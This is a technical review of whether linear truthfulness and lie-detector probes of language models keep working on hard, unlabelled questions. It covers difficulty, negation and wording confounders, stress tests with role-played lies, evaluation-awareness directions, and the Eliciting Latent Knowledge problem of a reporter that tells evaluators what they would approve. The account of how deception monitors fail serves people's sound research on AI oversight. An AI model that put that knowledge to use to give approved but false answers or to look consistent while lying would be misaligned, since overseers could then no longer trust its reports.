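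Re-centring is safer when the share of true statements is known in advance. For yes-no questions, exactly half the statements in the contrast pairs described earlier are true, so their average score estimates the intercept on hard questions without any labels. For open-ended questions, the share is not known, because two candidate answers to a question that nobody can check may both be wrong.

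## Difficulty, ignorance and wording as rival explanations of the score

When a probe's scores for hard statements shift as a group, something besides truth has moved the activations along the probe's direction. The most likely causes are the model's expected accuracy on the question, whether it has any information about the subject, and the wording. All three tend to change as questions get harder, but they don't all make the probe fail the same invariance test.

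### Predicting success before there is an answer

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested how well a probe can predict a model's success from the question alone. They recorded the activation at the last token of each question, then let the model answer and marked the answer right or wrong. They trained a difference-in-means probe on these activations to separate the questions the model went on to get right from those it got wrong. The model had not yet written anything when the activations were recorded, so the probe's output could not depend on a written answer.

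They trained the probe on TriviaQA and tested it on five other sets of questions, using six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained a classifier using only a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model, without the open models' activations. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

| Test questions | Probe on activations | Classifier on the text |
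|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The text classifier beat the probe on TriviaQA for five of the six models, so a high AUROC there does not necessarily reflect anything specific to the model. The probe beat the classifier on most other datasets, which is better evidence that the activations contain information about the model's own competence.

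Probes trained on TriviaQA did not transfer to GSM8K, even with more training questions. Probes trained on GSM8K predicted success there reasonably well, so the activations did contain a usable signal. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness lie along different directions. But the TriviaQA probes did well on simple sums, so the number of steps seems a more likely cause of the failure than arithmetic itself, as with the counting tasks that Poulis and colleagues built.

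The extreme scores suggest that the probe measures something like confidence. Among the birth years that Mistral 7B got right, Charles Darwin's and Albert Einstein's had the highest scores. Questions that models answered with "I don't know" scored lower than questions they answered incorrectly.

### How expected success would shift a truth score

The activation that a truthfulness probe reads after the answer still contains information about the question. Suppose researchers train a difference-in-means probe on a model's own answers to equal numbers of familiar and obscure questions. The model gets 90% of the familiar questions right and 30% of the obscure ones. Familiar questions then account for 75% of the correct answers but only 12.5% of the wrong ones.

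Let λ be the difference between the average true and false activations at a fixed level of familiarity, and D the difference between the average familiar and obscure activations. If the two effects simply add up, the probe's weights are

w = λ + (0.75 − 0.125)D = λ + 0.625D

The probe's score depends partly on familiarity because familiarity helped to predict the labels. If λ and D are perpendicular and equally long, moving from a familiar question to an obscure one lowers the score by 62.5% of the gap in score between true and false answers. The drop is the same whether or not the answer is true, so this is a scalar failure.

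With a gap of 2, a standard deviation of 1 and a cut-off that suits familiar questions, the probe would accept 84% of true familiar answers, but only 40% of true obscure answers and about 1% of false obscure ones. A probe that partly tracks expected success therefore errs by rejecting true answers to hard questions. Azaria and Mitchell found shifts in the opposite direction, as did Bao and colleagues. Their probes accepted too many answers, so expected success alone can't explain those shifts.

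The problem is worse if the probe detects only familiarity. In the same example, its AUROC on the mixed set is 0.81, which is within the range that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found for TriviaQA. Its AUROC on obscure questions alone is 0.5. The mixed-set AUROC does not reveal this configural failure on hard questions.

### Statements the model knows nothing about

A linear probe computes a score, w·x + b, for any activation it receives, including one from a statement about which the model has no information. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested such statements by inventing cities, medicines and words and making claims about them that no model could have learned, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They mixed these claims with true and false statements about real cities, medicines and words, and tested 16 open models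 with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

The researchers let two-way probes abstain through conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to turn a score into a set of plausible labels. When the set contained both "true" and "false", or neither, they counted the statement as neither true nor false. The probes still often confidently labelled the invented statements true or false.

A small example shows why training on known statements can't prevent this. Suppose a model's activations have two entries, with known true statements at (1, 0), known false ones at (−1, 0) and unknown ones at (0, 1). With b = 0, the following probes agree perfectly on every known statement.

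| Weights | Known true | Known false | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Labels for known statements give no reason to prefer one row to another. A difference-in-means probe would have the direction (1, 0). Its score of 0 for unknown statements looks like appropriate uncertainty, but only because of where those statements happen to lie. If they were at (0.8, 1) instead, the same probe would score them 0.8, almost as high as known truths.

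When a language model doesn't know whether a statement is true, the probe's score no longer reflects the same construct, which is a configural failure. The factor model assumes that every statement has some level of the trait, here the language model's verdict on whether the statement is true. An unknown statement has no such verdict, so its score depends on other properties, such as how unfamiliar the names are. The probe therefore has no way to rank an unknown true statement above a false one.

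Most sets of hard questions would mix known and unknown statements. If a share u is unknown, and true and false unknown statements get the same average score m, the measured loading and intercept become

k_measured = (1 − u)k
a_measured = (1 − u)a + um

If the model has no verdict on 40% of the statements, a loading of 2 falls to 1.2. It would fall by the same amount if the model had a verdict on every statement but 20% of its verdicts were wrong, which is the case the 2p − 1 correction covers. A configural failure on some of the statements can therefore be mistaken for a metric failure across the whole set.

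Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe combines three classifiers, each of which separates one kind of statement (true, false or unknown) from the other two. It outperformed the two-way probes on the kind of statement it was trained on and on other topics. They conclude that models encode a third signal. They also conclude that models encode truth and falsehood asymmetrically, because the directions of the "true" and "false" classifiers were far from opposite.

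The evidence for a third signal is stronger than the evidence for asymmetry. In the two-entry example, truth and falsehood are exact opposites, yet their widest-margin classifiers are perpendicular. The classifier separating true statements from the other two groups has weights (1, −1), and the one separating false statements from the other two has weights (−1, −1). Including unknown statements among the negatives is enough to tilt both directions. However, the third signal may partly be a response to strange words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented names are only a stand-in for facts a model has not learned.

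### Changing the label of unknown statements

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured how far a probe's boundary moves when invented or fictional statements are relabelled as true. They trained a probe to separate true statements from all others, then relabelled the invented statements as true and retrained it. They did the same with fictional statements, such as one placing Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. For each new probe, they measured "retractions", the share of real true statements that the original probe had classified as true and the new one did not.

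The median retraction rate across 21 models was below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word definitions, so the verdicts on familiar truths hardly depended on how the researchers had labelled the unknown statements. But a low retraction rate doesn't show how a probe will treat hard statements. In the two-entry example, changing the weights from (1, −1) to (1, 1) causes no retractions, yet it reverses the verdict on every unknown statement.

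Dies and colleagues also put 100 of the invented or fictional statements into the prompt and asked the models to judge real ones. The models' own answers were much less stable than the probes. With invented statements about cities, the median retraction rate was slightly above 50%, compared with 17–27% for fictional ones. These figures aren't directly comparable with the probe results, because a long prompt full of strange claims has effects beyond those of changing a label. Models could also answer that a statement was neither true nor false, which counted as a retraction.

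The statements that lost their "true" verdict included rare concepts, such as "ptomaine", in 15 of the 21 models, and ambiguous names in 10. For example, one statement places Lima in the United States, which is true of the city in Ohio. These themes came from an exploratory analysis in which another language model proposed the labels, but they suggest that verdicts on rare subjects change more easily.

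### The same statement with different surface features

Hard questions often have longer sentences and less common words. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, studied the effect of such surface features by changing the text while keeping its meaning. They added typos and punctuation, rearranged the words in sentences to sound like Yoda, and translated sentences into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses their truth value.

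The researchers trained a new ceiling probe on each changed version of the text, so a low AUROC could not be due to a direction learned from the original wording. On the simple statements collected by Azaria and Mitchell, the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B started at 0.96 or higher. It fell as the text became less probable to the model, whether the researchers used a linear probe, a neural network or the model's own answers. Translation also lowered it, although the translated text was no less probable than the original.

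If hard questions have this effect, the ceiling drops, and there may be no transfer gap to reveal the drop. The drop would most likely reflect a weaker loading, which is a metric failure, though noisier activations could also cause it. The size of the effect is uncertain. Haller and colleagues report slopes of −1.76 and −0.53 for the decline in two analyses of the same model, type of probe and exam questions.

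When the analysis was limited to exam questions that the model had answered correctly, AUROC was higher but declined about as steeply. This makes ignorance of the facts a less likely explanation, although a model that can answer a clean question may still be unable to read one full of typos. Unusual wording did not explain the differences between subjects. AUROC fell less for some subjects whose questions were improbable from the start, such as electrical engineering, than for history, whose questions were written in more predictable language.

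Length and format may affect a probe's score even when the wording is natural. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations ending in a lie, but poorly to longer formats.

### Negation and the second truth direction

Negation had no noticeable effect on the neural-network probes that Haller and colleagues retrained, but it is a serious problem for probes that were not trained on it. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for LLaMA 30B. It classified 81–83% of scientific statements correctly. On negated scientific statements, accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. The classifier ranked many of them backwards, so the loading was probably negative. Training on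 the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements only to 53–60%.

A better account of the problem came from Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found that truth occupies two dimensions in the activations, one for truth in general and one whose sign depends on whether the sentence is negated. In simplified form,

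x = c + tg + tph

where t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one, c is a constant, and g and h are the two directions. The difference between true and false is 2(g + h) for affirmative sentences and 2(g − h) for negated ones. If g and h are perpendicular, a probe trained only on affirmative sentences, with w = g + h, has the loading

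k_negated = 2(|g|² − |h|²)

This is negative whenever h is longer than g, as it seems to be in the early layers where Poulis and colleagues saw reversed rankings. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences cancels h and leaves g, which works for both kinds of sentence. Bürger and colleagues used this idea to build a classifier that distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy.

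Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad later found that this classifier transferred poorly between topics when the test included unknown statements, but that pushing activations along its truth direction clearly affected the models' output. They measured how much more the push changed the probability of the correct answer than that of a random answer. The standardised effect was 0.41, compared with 0.16 for a difference-in-means probe and 0.44 for their own probe.

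The same algebra applies if p stands for difficulty, with +1 for easy statements and −1 for hard ones. Easy statements then contain only the sum g + h, so adding more of them would not show how much of the direction would reverse on hard questions. Researchers solved this problem for negation by labelling negated sentences, which takes no expertise, but they have no such labels for hard statements.

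Levinstein and Herrmann also make a conceptual argument that doesn't depend on negation. Labelled statements are all easy to check, so among them truth coincides with properties such as "true and easily verified online" or "true and commonly believed". A probe that detected one of these properties would do just as well in training as one that detected truth. But if it detected "true and easily verified", it would score every statement that nobody could verify as false, so its score wouldn't depend on truth for exactly the questions people wanted the probe to answer.

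Unsupervised training has the same problem, because the probabilities of "true and commonly believed" and its opposite also add up to one. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied contrast-consistent search to sentences paired with their negations, its accuracy was only 50–57%. In two of the three layers they tested, the probe had mainly learned which sentence contained the negation.

### Lie detectors under stress

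In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (September 2026) tested probes on cases where truth does not coincide with the features that usually accompany it. They asked models to play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and compared the characters' false answers with true ones from the ordinary assistant. In the stricter version, both answers appeared after the instruction to play the character, so a probe could not distinguish them by detecting the instruction.

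They added three tests for specific confounders. In the likelihood test, the prompt contained examples that rewarded wrong answers, which made the false answer more probable. In the belief test, the model played a character who privately believed something false. In the compliance test, the false answer followed a formatting instruction, such as using square brackets, and the true answer broke it. The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

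| Probe | Character test | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on plain statements | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Trained on the same statements in chat format | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Reads the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' new probe | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.07 is a nearly complete reversal, and as clear a configural failure as the one with negated sentences. Ignorance can't explain the failures on the character test, because von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the models answered correctly as ordinary assistants. Presenting the training statements as a chat and reading the activation at the end of the turn raised the AUROC on that test from 0.61 to 0.89, so format also made a large difference.

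None of these tests varied difficulty, but the likelihood test is indirectly relevant. On easy questions, the true answer is usually also the one the model finds most probable. On questions that invite a common misconception, the false answer may be more probable, so a probe for likelihood would have a weaker or negative loading there. It would also classify too many of a model's own answers as true, since a model tends to write what it finds probable. That could explain the upward shifts found by Azaria and Mitchell and by Bao and colleagues, though the two probes trained on simple statements did very well on the likelihood test.

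The new probe owes its results mainly to its training data, which included ordinary statements and questions with instructions to give the wrong answer. On those questions, the true answer was improbable and went against the instructions. The probe's perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are therefore unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. The character test is better evidence, because no such characters appeared in training. But there are probably other confounders. With Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three confounder tests but had an AUROC of 0.17 on the stricter character test.

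### How much of a score belongs to the prompt

The most detailed study of prompts concerns evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model's activations indicate that someone is testing it. Researchers usually measure this with the difference between the model's average activations on prompts that announce a test and its average activations on ordinary prompts. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and paired them in all 36 combinations, keeping the task text the same.

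Two directions from the same pair of prompts, fitted to separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Two directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large. The choice of prompts also determined whether measured awareness rose or fell with model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between the two ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the pair, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15.

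Noël analysed these scores with generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the early 1970s for measurements that depend on choices made by the person measuring. When several examiners mark students' essays on several topics, the student is the object of measurement, and examiners and topics are "facets" of the design. The theory divides the variance of the marks into a part due to differences between students, a part due to each facet, and parts due to interactions, as when one examiner favours a style that another dislikes. A uniformly strict examiner doesn't affect the ranking of students, but an interaction between examiner and student does, and more examiners are needed to average it out. For Noël's data, with models in place of students, the reliability of a comparison is

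Eρ² = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₚ/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣ/(kn))

where σ²ₘ is the variance between models, σ²ₘₚ and σ²ₘᵢ are the variances of the interactions of models with prompts and with sets of test items, σ²ᵣ is the rest, and k and n are the numbers of prompts and item sets.

Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. With one prompt pair and one set of items, reliability was 0.018, compared with a common standard of 0.80. Unlimited items would raise it to 0.021 and unlimited prompts to 0.541. If models differ as much as published scores suggest, about nine prompt pairs would be enough to reach 0.80.

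The 0.8% would probably not carry over to truthfulness probes. It depends on how much the four models differ, and their average scores over all prompts were within 0.023 of each other. A truthfulness probe scores statements instead of models, and true and false statements can score very differently. The cosine of 0.37 may not carry over either. In Noël's experiment, the prompts define the two classes, so changing them changes the concept. With a truthfulness probe, true and false statements usually share a prompt, so subtracting one class's average from the other's cancels much of the prompt's effect.

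The design does carry over. Suppose the drop in loading from easy to hard questions varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3. An experiment with one prompt then has an uncertainty of at least 0.3 about the typical drop, however many statements it includes. Nine prompts would reduce that minimum to 0.1. Most of the experiments on difficulty used one prompt or a few, so their results are less precise than their numbers of statements suggest.

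### Controls that separate the explanations

**Shuffled labels** show what score a method gets when there is no concept to find. Noël adapted this check from John Hewitt and Percy Liang's 2019 control tasks, in which researchers randomise the labels, retrain the probe and subtract its score from the real one. The shuffled-label AUROC can be well above 0.5 if researchers choose the best of many layers. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, a published score corresponded to an AUROC of 0.71, while shuffled labels gave an average of 0.65 or 0.71, depending on which of two prompt formats in the original code Noël used. However, shuffling also destroys any link between the labels and difficulty or wording, so a probe that detects either of these will also pass this check.

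**Question-only baselines** test whether a truthfulness probe is measuring expected success. Researchers fit a second probe to the activation at the end of the question and compare its AUROC with that of the truthfulness probe. If the two are about equal, the answer added no information. A classifier given only the text is another useful baseline. Counting words separated the two classes in Noël's test set with an AUROC of 0.993, so a high score on that set was weak evidence that a probe had detected anything more.

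**Matched difficulty** is a stricter test. Researchers give the model a true and a false answer to the same question and subtract one probe score from the other. Everything that depends only on the question cancels, and the average difference estimates the loading. The AUROC of the earlier example probe, which detected only familiarity, would fall from 0.81 to 0.5 on this test.

Even in matched pairs, the wording of true and false answers can differ systematically, for example if true answers tend to be longer, so researchers should also reword the answers without changing their meaning. The table shows what to expect from a probe that initially has a high AUROC on a mixed set of questions and answers.

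| What the probe detects | Question-only probe | Pairs with the same question | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected success | about as good | 0.5 | little change |
| Wording of the answer | worse | still high | falls |
| Truth | worse | still high | little change |

Ignorance needs a different check, because it mostly lowers AUROC. Adding invented statements like those of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad would show how a probe scores text about things the model doesn't know. If the invented statements score as high as known truths, a high score on a hard question may mean very little. Experts don't have to label these statements, but made-up names might not produce the same activations as real obscure facts.

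The average of the two scores in a matched pair can reveal a scalar failure, though their difference can't, because exactly one of the two answers is true, as in a contrast pair. Plotting this average against the success predicted from the question alone would show whether expected success shifts the score.

Each of these comparisons needs several prompts, and the most informative design presents every easy and hard statement in every prompt. If the score drops on hard statements with one prompt but not with another, the effect of difficulty depends on the wording. A drop that appears with every prompt is more likely to come from the questions themselves. The extra prompts need more computing time but no new labels.

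## Testing a probe where nobody can check the answers

Every experiment described so far had labels for its hard questions. The ceiling probe, the regression for loadings and intercepts, and Platt scaling all depend on those labels. If nobody can check the answers, none of these methods works, and a probe can fail without anyone noticing. Canavan and colleagues warn of this risk when people rely on unsupervised methods, for instance to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would miss.

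### What a careful person would say

The best-known account of the problem is the Alignment Research Center's 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Those actions might include replacing the diamond with a fake. The developers therefore train an add-on called the "reporter" to use the system's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. For this training, the developers can label only situations simple enough for people to be sure what happened.

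Two different reporters would fit these labels. One is a "direct translator", which puts what the system has inferred into human terms, and the other is a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. If the labels are perfect, both reporters answer every training question correctly, so there is no reason to prefer the translator. If people make mistakes, the simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces those mistakes.

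*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that training on an evaluator's feedback can produce a system that gives whatever answer the evaluator would approve. This can happen even if the feedback is always right during training, as long as it would sometimes be wrong elsewhere and the training method has no preference among systems that perform optimally in training. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every optimal system gives the answers the evaluator would approve. In the paper's example, an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect, and the system may learn to predict the engineer's verdict, even on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

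The theorem covers training that depends only on a system's behaviour, so it does not apply directly to probes. A linear probe is also too simple to simulate a person, so it could track human opinion only if the language model already represented that opinion along some direction. However, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) argues that such representations are likely, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict what they write.

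Suppose careful people judge every easy statement correctly but misjudge 30% of hard ones, with equal error rates for true and false statements. Suppose also that a probe scores 1 for every statement these people would call true and 0 for every other statement. The table shows its results on 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard statements, half of them true.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| True statements that score 1 | 500 of 500 | 350 of 500 |
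| False statements that score 1 | 0 of 500 | 150 of 500 |
| All statements that score 1 | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 |
| Statements whose score and their negation's score add up to 1 | all | all |
| AUROC for truth | 1.00 | 0.70 |

On hard questions, a random true statement outscores a random false one with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The two tie with probability 0.42, and ties count half towards AUROC, so the AUROC is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. Without labels, researchers would see only the third and fourth rows, which are the same for easy and hard statements.

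This probe is perfectly invariant as a measure of human opinion. If researchers had several such probes with independent noise, factor analysis would find one factor, with the same loadings, intercepts and residual variances in both groups. The probes would pass every invariance test that psychologists use and still misjudge 30% or more of the hard statements. Invariance shows that the scores measure the same thing in both groups, but it doesn't show that they measure truth. Wu and colleagues draw this distinction between a factor and a construct.

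### Consistency under negation

Burns and colleagues trained probes to give "Yes" and "No" probabilities that add up to one, expecting few features other than truth to have this property. Checking whether the probabilities add up to one can also test a probe on questions nobody can answer. The test assumes that exactly one of the two answers is true, which fails for vague questions and those with a false premise.

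The test can reveal errors, because if a probe gives a statement and its negation the same verdict, one verdict must be wrong. A probe that does this for 20% of pairs is wrong on at least 10% of the statements. The test sets no upper limit on errors, though. The probe for human opinion always gives a statement and its negation opposite verdicts, yet it is wrong on 30% of hard statements.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can be perfectly consistent while tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text 0 when a question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. This probe is perfectly consistent and confident, so it gets the best possible score under Burns and colleagues' criterion. The proof establishes that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe could compute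 every such property or that training would find such a probe.

"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" shows that unsupervised training can find features unrelated to truth. The researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and applied three unsupervised methods to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to 50%, which is chance. Two methods sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and the third, contrast-consistent search, did so in many of its runs.

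Another of their experiments resembles the human-opinion problem more closely. The prompt described a character called Alice, whose opinion about a text's topic was correct unless the text was about companies. She got those wrong because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the probes trained with contrast-consistent search predicted Alice's wrong answers about companies while doing well on the other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. The two other methods mostly gave the correct answers.

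A richer set of logical tests might exclude more of these features. Burns and colleagues suggest, for example, using conjunctions to work out which end of a direction means "true". But a sensible person's beliefs would also pass such tests, so Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist. Christiano, Cotra and Xu suspect that a dishonest reporter could always find a way to look consistent, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth, though they describe this argument as far from conclusive.

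Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, measured consistency on harmful claims, such as stereotypes, and their safe counterparts. Their contradiction index is

CI = p⁺q⁺ + p⁻q⁻

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the scores of the safe claim followed by "Yes" and "No", and q⁺ and q⁻ are those of the harmful claim. Scores of 0.92, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.89 give an index of 0.17, which indicates little contradiction. Swapping the two claims also gives 0.17, so a probe that endorsed every stereotype would look equally consistent.

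They also ran a useful control, replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This made the consistency measures worse for some models, as it should if the scores depend on what "not" means. It did not make them worse for other models, which suggests that those models' original results depended little on negation.

Contrast pairs also provide the check on the intercept mentioned earlier, because exactly half of their statements are true. But the check becomes useless if researchers use the hard questions to recompute the averages that contrast-consistent search subtracts, because the average score will then be the same whatever the original intercept was. The documentation for *aiDIF*, a software package that tests whether automated essay scoring treats groups of students differently, similarly warns researchers not to subtract intercepts from separately normalised scales without first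 linking them.

Training probes to be consistent has helped little. EleutherAI, a research group, trained probes with added terms for negation and for agreement between paraphrases. Using the finetuned models from Mallen and colleagues' work, it trained the probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. Averaged over all layers, the best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for difference-in-means probes, and the negation term made results worse. Consistency may still be a useful test, but passing it is weaker evidence for a probe that was trained to be consistent.

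### Agreement between probes and prompts

Researchers can also compare several probes on questions without labels. If two probes disagree about a statement, at least one is wrong. Researchers must assume that the probes' errors are independent to draw any conclusion from their agreement.

Under that assumption, three probes would be enough to estimate accuracy without labels. Suppose each probe is equally accurate on true and false statements. If p₁ is the accuracy of the first and g₁₂ is the share of statements on which the first two agree, then

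(2p₁ − 1)² = (2g₁₂ − 1)(2g₁₃ − 1)/(2g₂₃ − 1)

which has the same form as the earlier formula for a loading. Now suppose that each probe matches careful human opinion 90% of the time, with independent slips. Any two agree on 82% of statements, and the formula gives an accuracy of 90%. On the hard statements in the earlier example, however, their accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%. The formula has estimated how accurately they track human opinion.

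In practice, probes share errors. Farquhar and colleagues compared contrast-consistent search with a method that ignores logical consistency and takes the direction of greatest variation between paired activations. The two methods agreed more often than they would have if their errors were independent, given their accuracies.

Canavan and colleagues tried combining 128 or 256 probes, hoping that at least some had detected truth. In one version, they gave each new probe a positive weight if it agreed with the existing combination on more than half the examples and a negative weight otherwise. On politicians' statements, every method except combinations built from the main directions of variation followed political leaning more closely than accuracy. No combination worked reliably across all their tests.

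Comparing prompts has the same limitation. Farquhar and colleagues tried three reasonable prompts on questions that invite common misconceptions. Telling Chinchilla to interpret the questions literally made unsupervised probes more accurate, but without labels nobody would have known which prompt to choose. Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can still be worth adding to the model's own answers and human judgments, even if it is no more accurate, as long as it makes different errors.

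### Anchor questions

To tell whether a probe tracks truth or human opinion, researchers need some hard questions where the two differ and the answer is known. These questions can serve as anchor items do in a questionnaire. Their labels have to come from a source that the people who labelled the training data did not have.

Experts are the most obvious source of labels. Mallen and colleagues describe a "sandwiching" design in which researchers develop a method using only non-experts' labels, then evaluate it against the judgment of experts who know more than the model. Christiano, Cotra and Xu suggest having people operate the vault and try to fool other people who are watching. Because the operators know what they planned, they can correctly label situations that the observers misjudge. AI assistants might extend the range of labels further.

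These labels rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but a reporter that simulates a better-informed observer would still pass. That second reporter would fail only when the AI system relied on something that even the best-informed people didn't understand. Anchors labelled by experts can therefore distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks lay opinion, but not from one that tracks expert opinion.

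Labeling statements by later events avoids relying on expert opinion. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose existence and position astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846, Johann Galle observed the planet through a telescope and corrected its calculated position by one degree. A laboratory could similarly record a probe's scores for statements about ongoing experiments and label the statements when the results arrive. The model will lack the information to predict some outcomes, so a low AUROC could reflect its ignorance rather than a failure of the probe. Questions that are eventually settled may also differ from those that never are.

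Computer-checked proofs are a third source of labels. A program can verify every step of a formal proof that is too long for anyone to read, and a verified proof of a statement's negation shows that the statement is false. The labels are reliable as long as the formal statement means the same as the English sentence given to the model. The result must also be absent from the model's training data. These labels cover only mathematics and related fields, so using them to justify a probe for biology would require a further assumption.

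Only the anchors that people get wrong can distinguish a truth probe from an opinion probe, but a few may be enough. Suppose a probe matches human opinion 90% of the time. On ten anchors that people get wrong, it has only about a 0.2% chance of getting five or more right. A probe that matches the truth 90% of the time would almost always get at least five right.

The number of anchors needed also depends on how many truth-like features a model represents. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a suggestion by Burns that there may be few enough to list and test individually. They disagree because they expect models to represent the beliefs of many kinds of people. If Burns is right, a small set of well-chosen anchors could rule out most of the alternatives. But if models do represent that many sets of beliefs, a probe could pass the test and still track the opinion of some group that happened to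 be right about every anchor.

To use anchors, we have to assume that the probe works the same way on unlabeled questions, much as psychologists have to assume that most items in a questionnaire are unbiased. Another problem, noted in the *aiDIF* documentation, is that an AI scorer can be exactly as biased as human scorers, in which case comparing them shows no difference.

### Extrapolating over difficulty

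With anchors at several levels of difficulty, researchers can estimate how a probe changes as questions get harder. Psychologists use moderated nonlinear factor analysis to let the parameters of a questionnaire vary with a continuous characteristic such as age, instead of comparing two groups. For a probe with labelled statements, let h be measured difficulty. A simple version is

a(h) = a₀ + a₁h
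k(h) = k₀ + k₁h
log σ²(h) = c₀ + c₁h

where a, k and σ are the intercept, loading and spread of the scores, as before. If a₁, k₁ and c₁ are all close to zero, the probe behaves in the same way throughout the labelled range.

It is tempting to extend these lines to questions harder than any with labels. Suppose 400 statements are spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 1, half of them true at every level, and σ is 1. If the intercept really does follow a straight line, its standard error is

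√[(1 + 12(h − ½)²)/400]

This is 0.05 in the middle of the range, 0.10 at h = 1 and 0.26 at h = 2.

The shape of the curve adds a larger uncertainty. If the loading is 2 on the easiest questions and 1 at h = 1, it might follow the line 2 − h or the exponential 2 × 2⁻ʰ. Within the labelled range, these differ by at most 0.09, less than the standard error of the loading. At h = 2, the line gives a loading of 0 and an AUROC of 0.50, while the exponential gives 0.5 and 0.64. At h = 3, the line gives a negative loading, so the probe would rank statements backwards.

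Real changes in AUROC may not be smooth. In the counting tasks that Poulis and colleagues built, extending a straight line through the AUROCs for two and three cities would give 0.6 for four cities and 0.4 for five, but the actual AUROC stayed at about 0.8.

Extrapolation does not help with the human-opinion problem if the labels come only from questions people judge correctly. In the earlier example, the loading would be constant over those questions, so any reasonable curve would predict the same loading on the hard questions, where it is actually 40% as large.

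### A protocol for a laboratory

The methods above suggest the following protocol. It is a proposal, not an established procedure.

1. Find suitable anchors. They should cover the same topics, kinds of task and difficulty as the questions the probe is meant for, and include true and false statements that careful non-experts misjudge. Choose the layer, prompts and cut-off before scoring them, and reserve half for a final test. If no suitable anchors exist, do not use the probe.

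2. Check consistency on the intended questions, which requires no labels. Compare verdicts on statements, their negations and several paraphrases, and repeat the check with "not" replaced by a meaningless string. If contradictions are much more common than on easy questions, refit the probe with more varied examples. If they remain common, do not use it. A pass only means that the next step is worthwhile.

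3. Measure AUROC on the unreserved anchors and compare it with that of a ceiling probe fitted to some of them and tested on the others. If both are low, do not use the probe, because the activations may contain no linearly readable answer. If only the easy-trained probe does badly, refit it on the unreserved anchors.

4. Examine the anchors that non-experts misjudge. If the probe mostly gives the non-experts' answers, refit it with more examples of this kind. If it still follows their opinion on new examples, do not use it, however good its overall AUROC.

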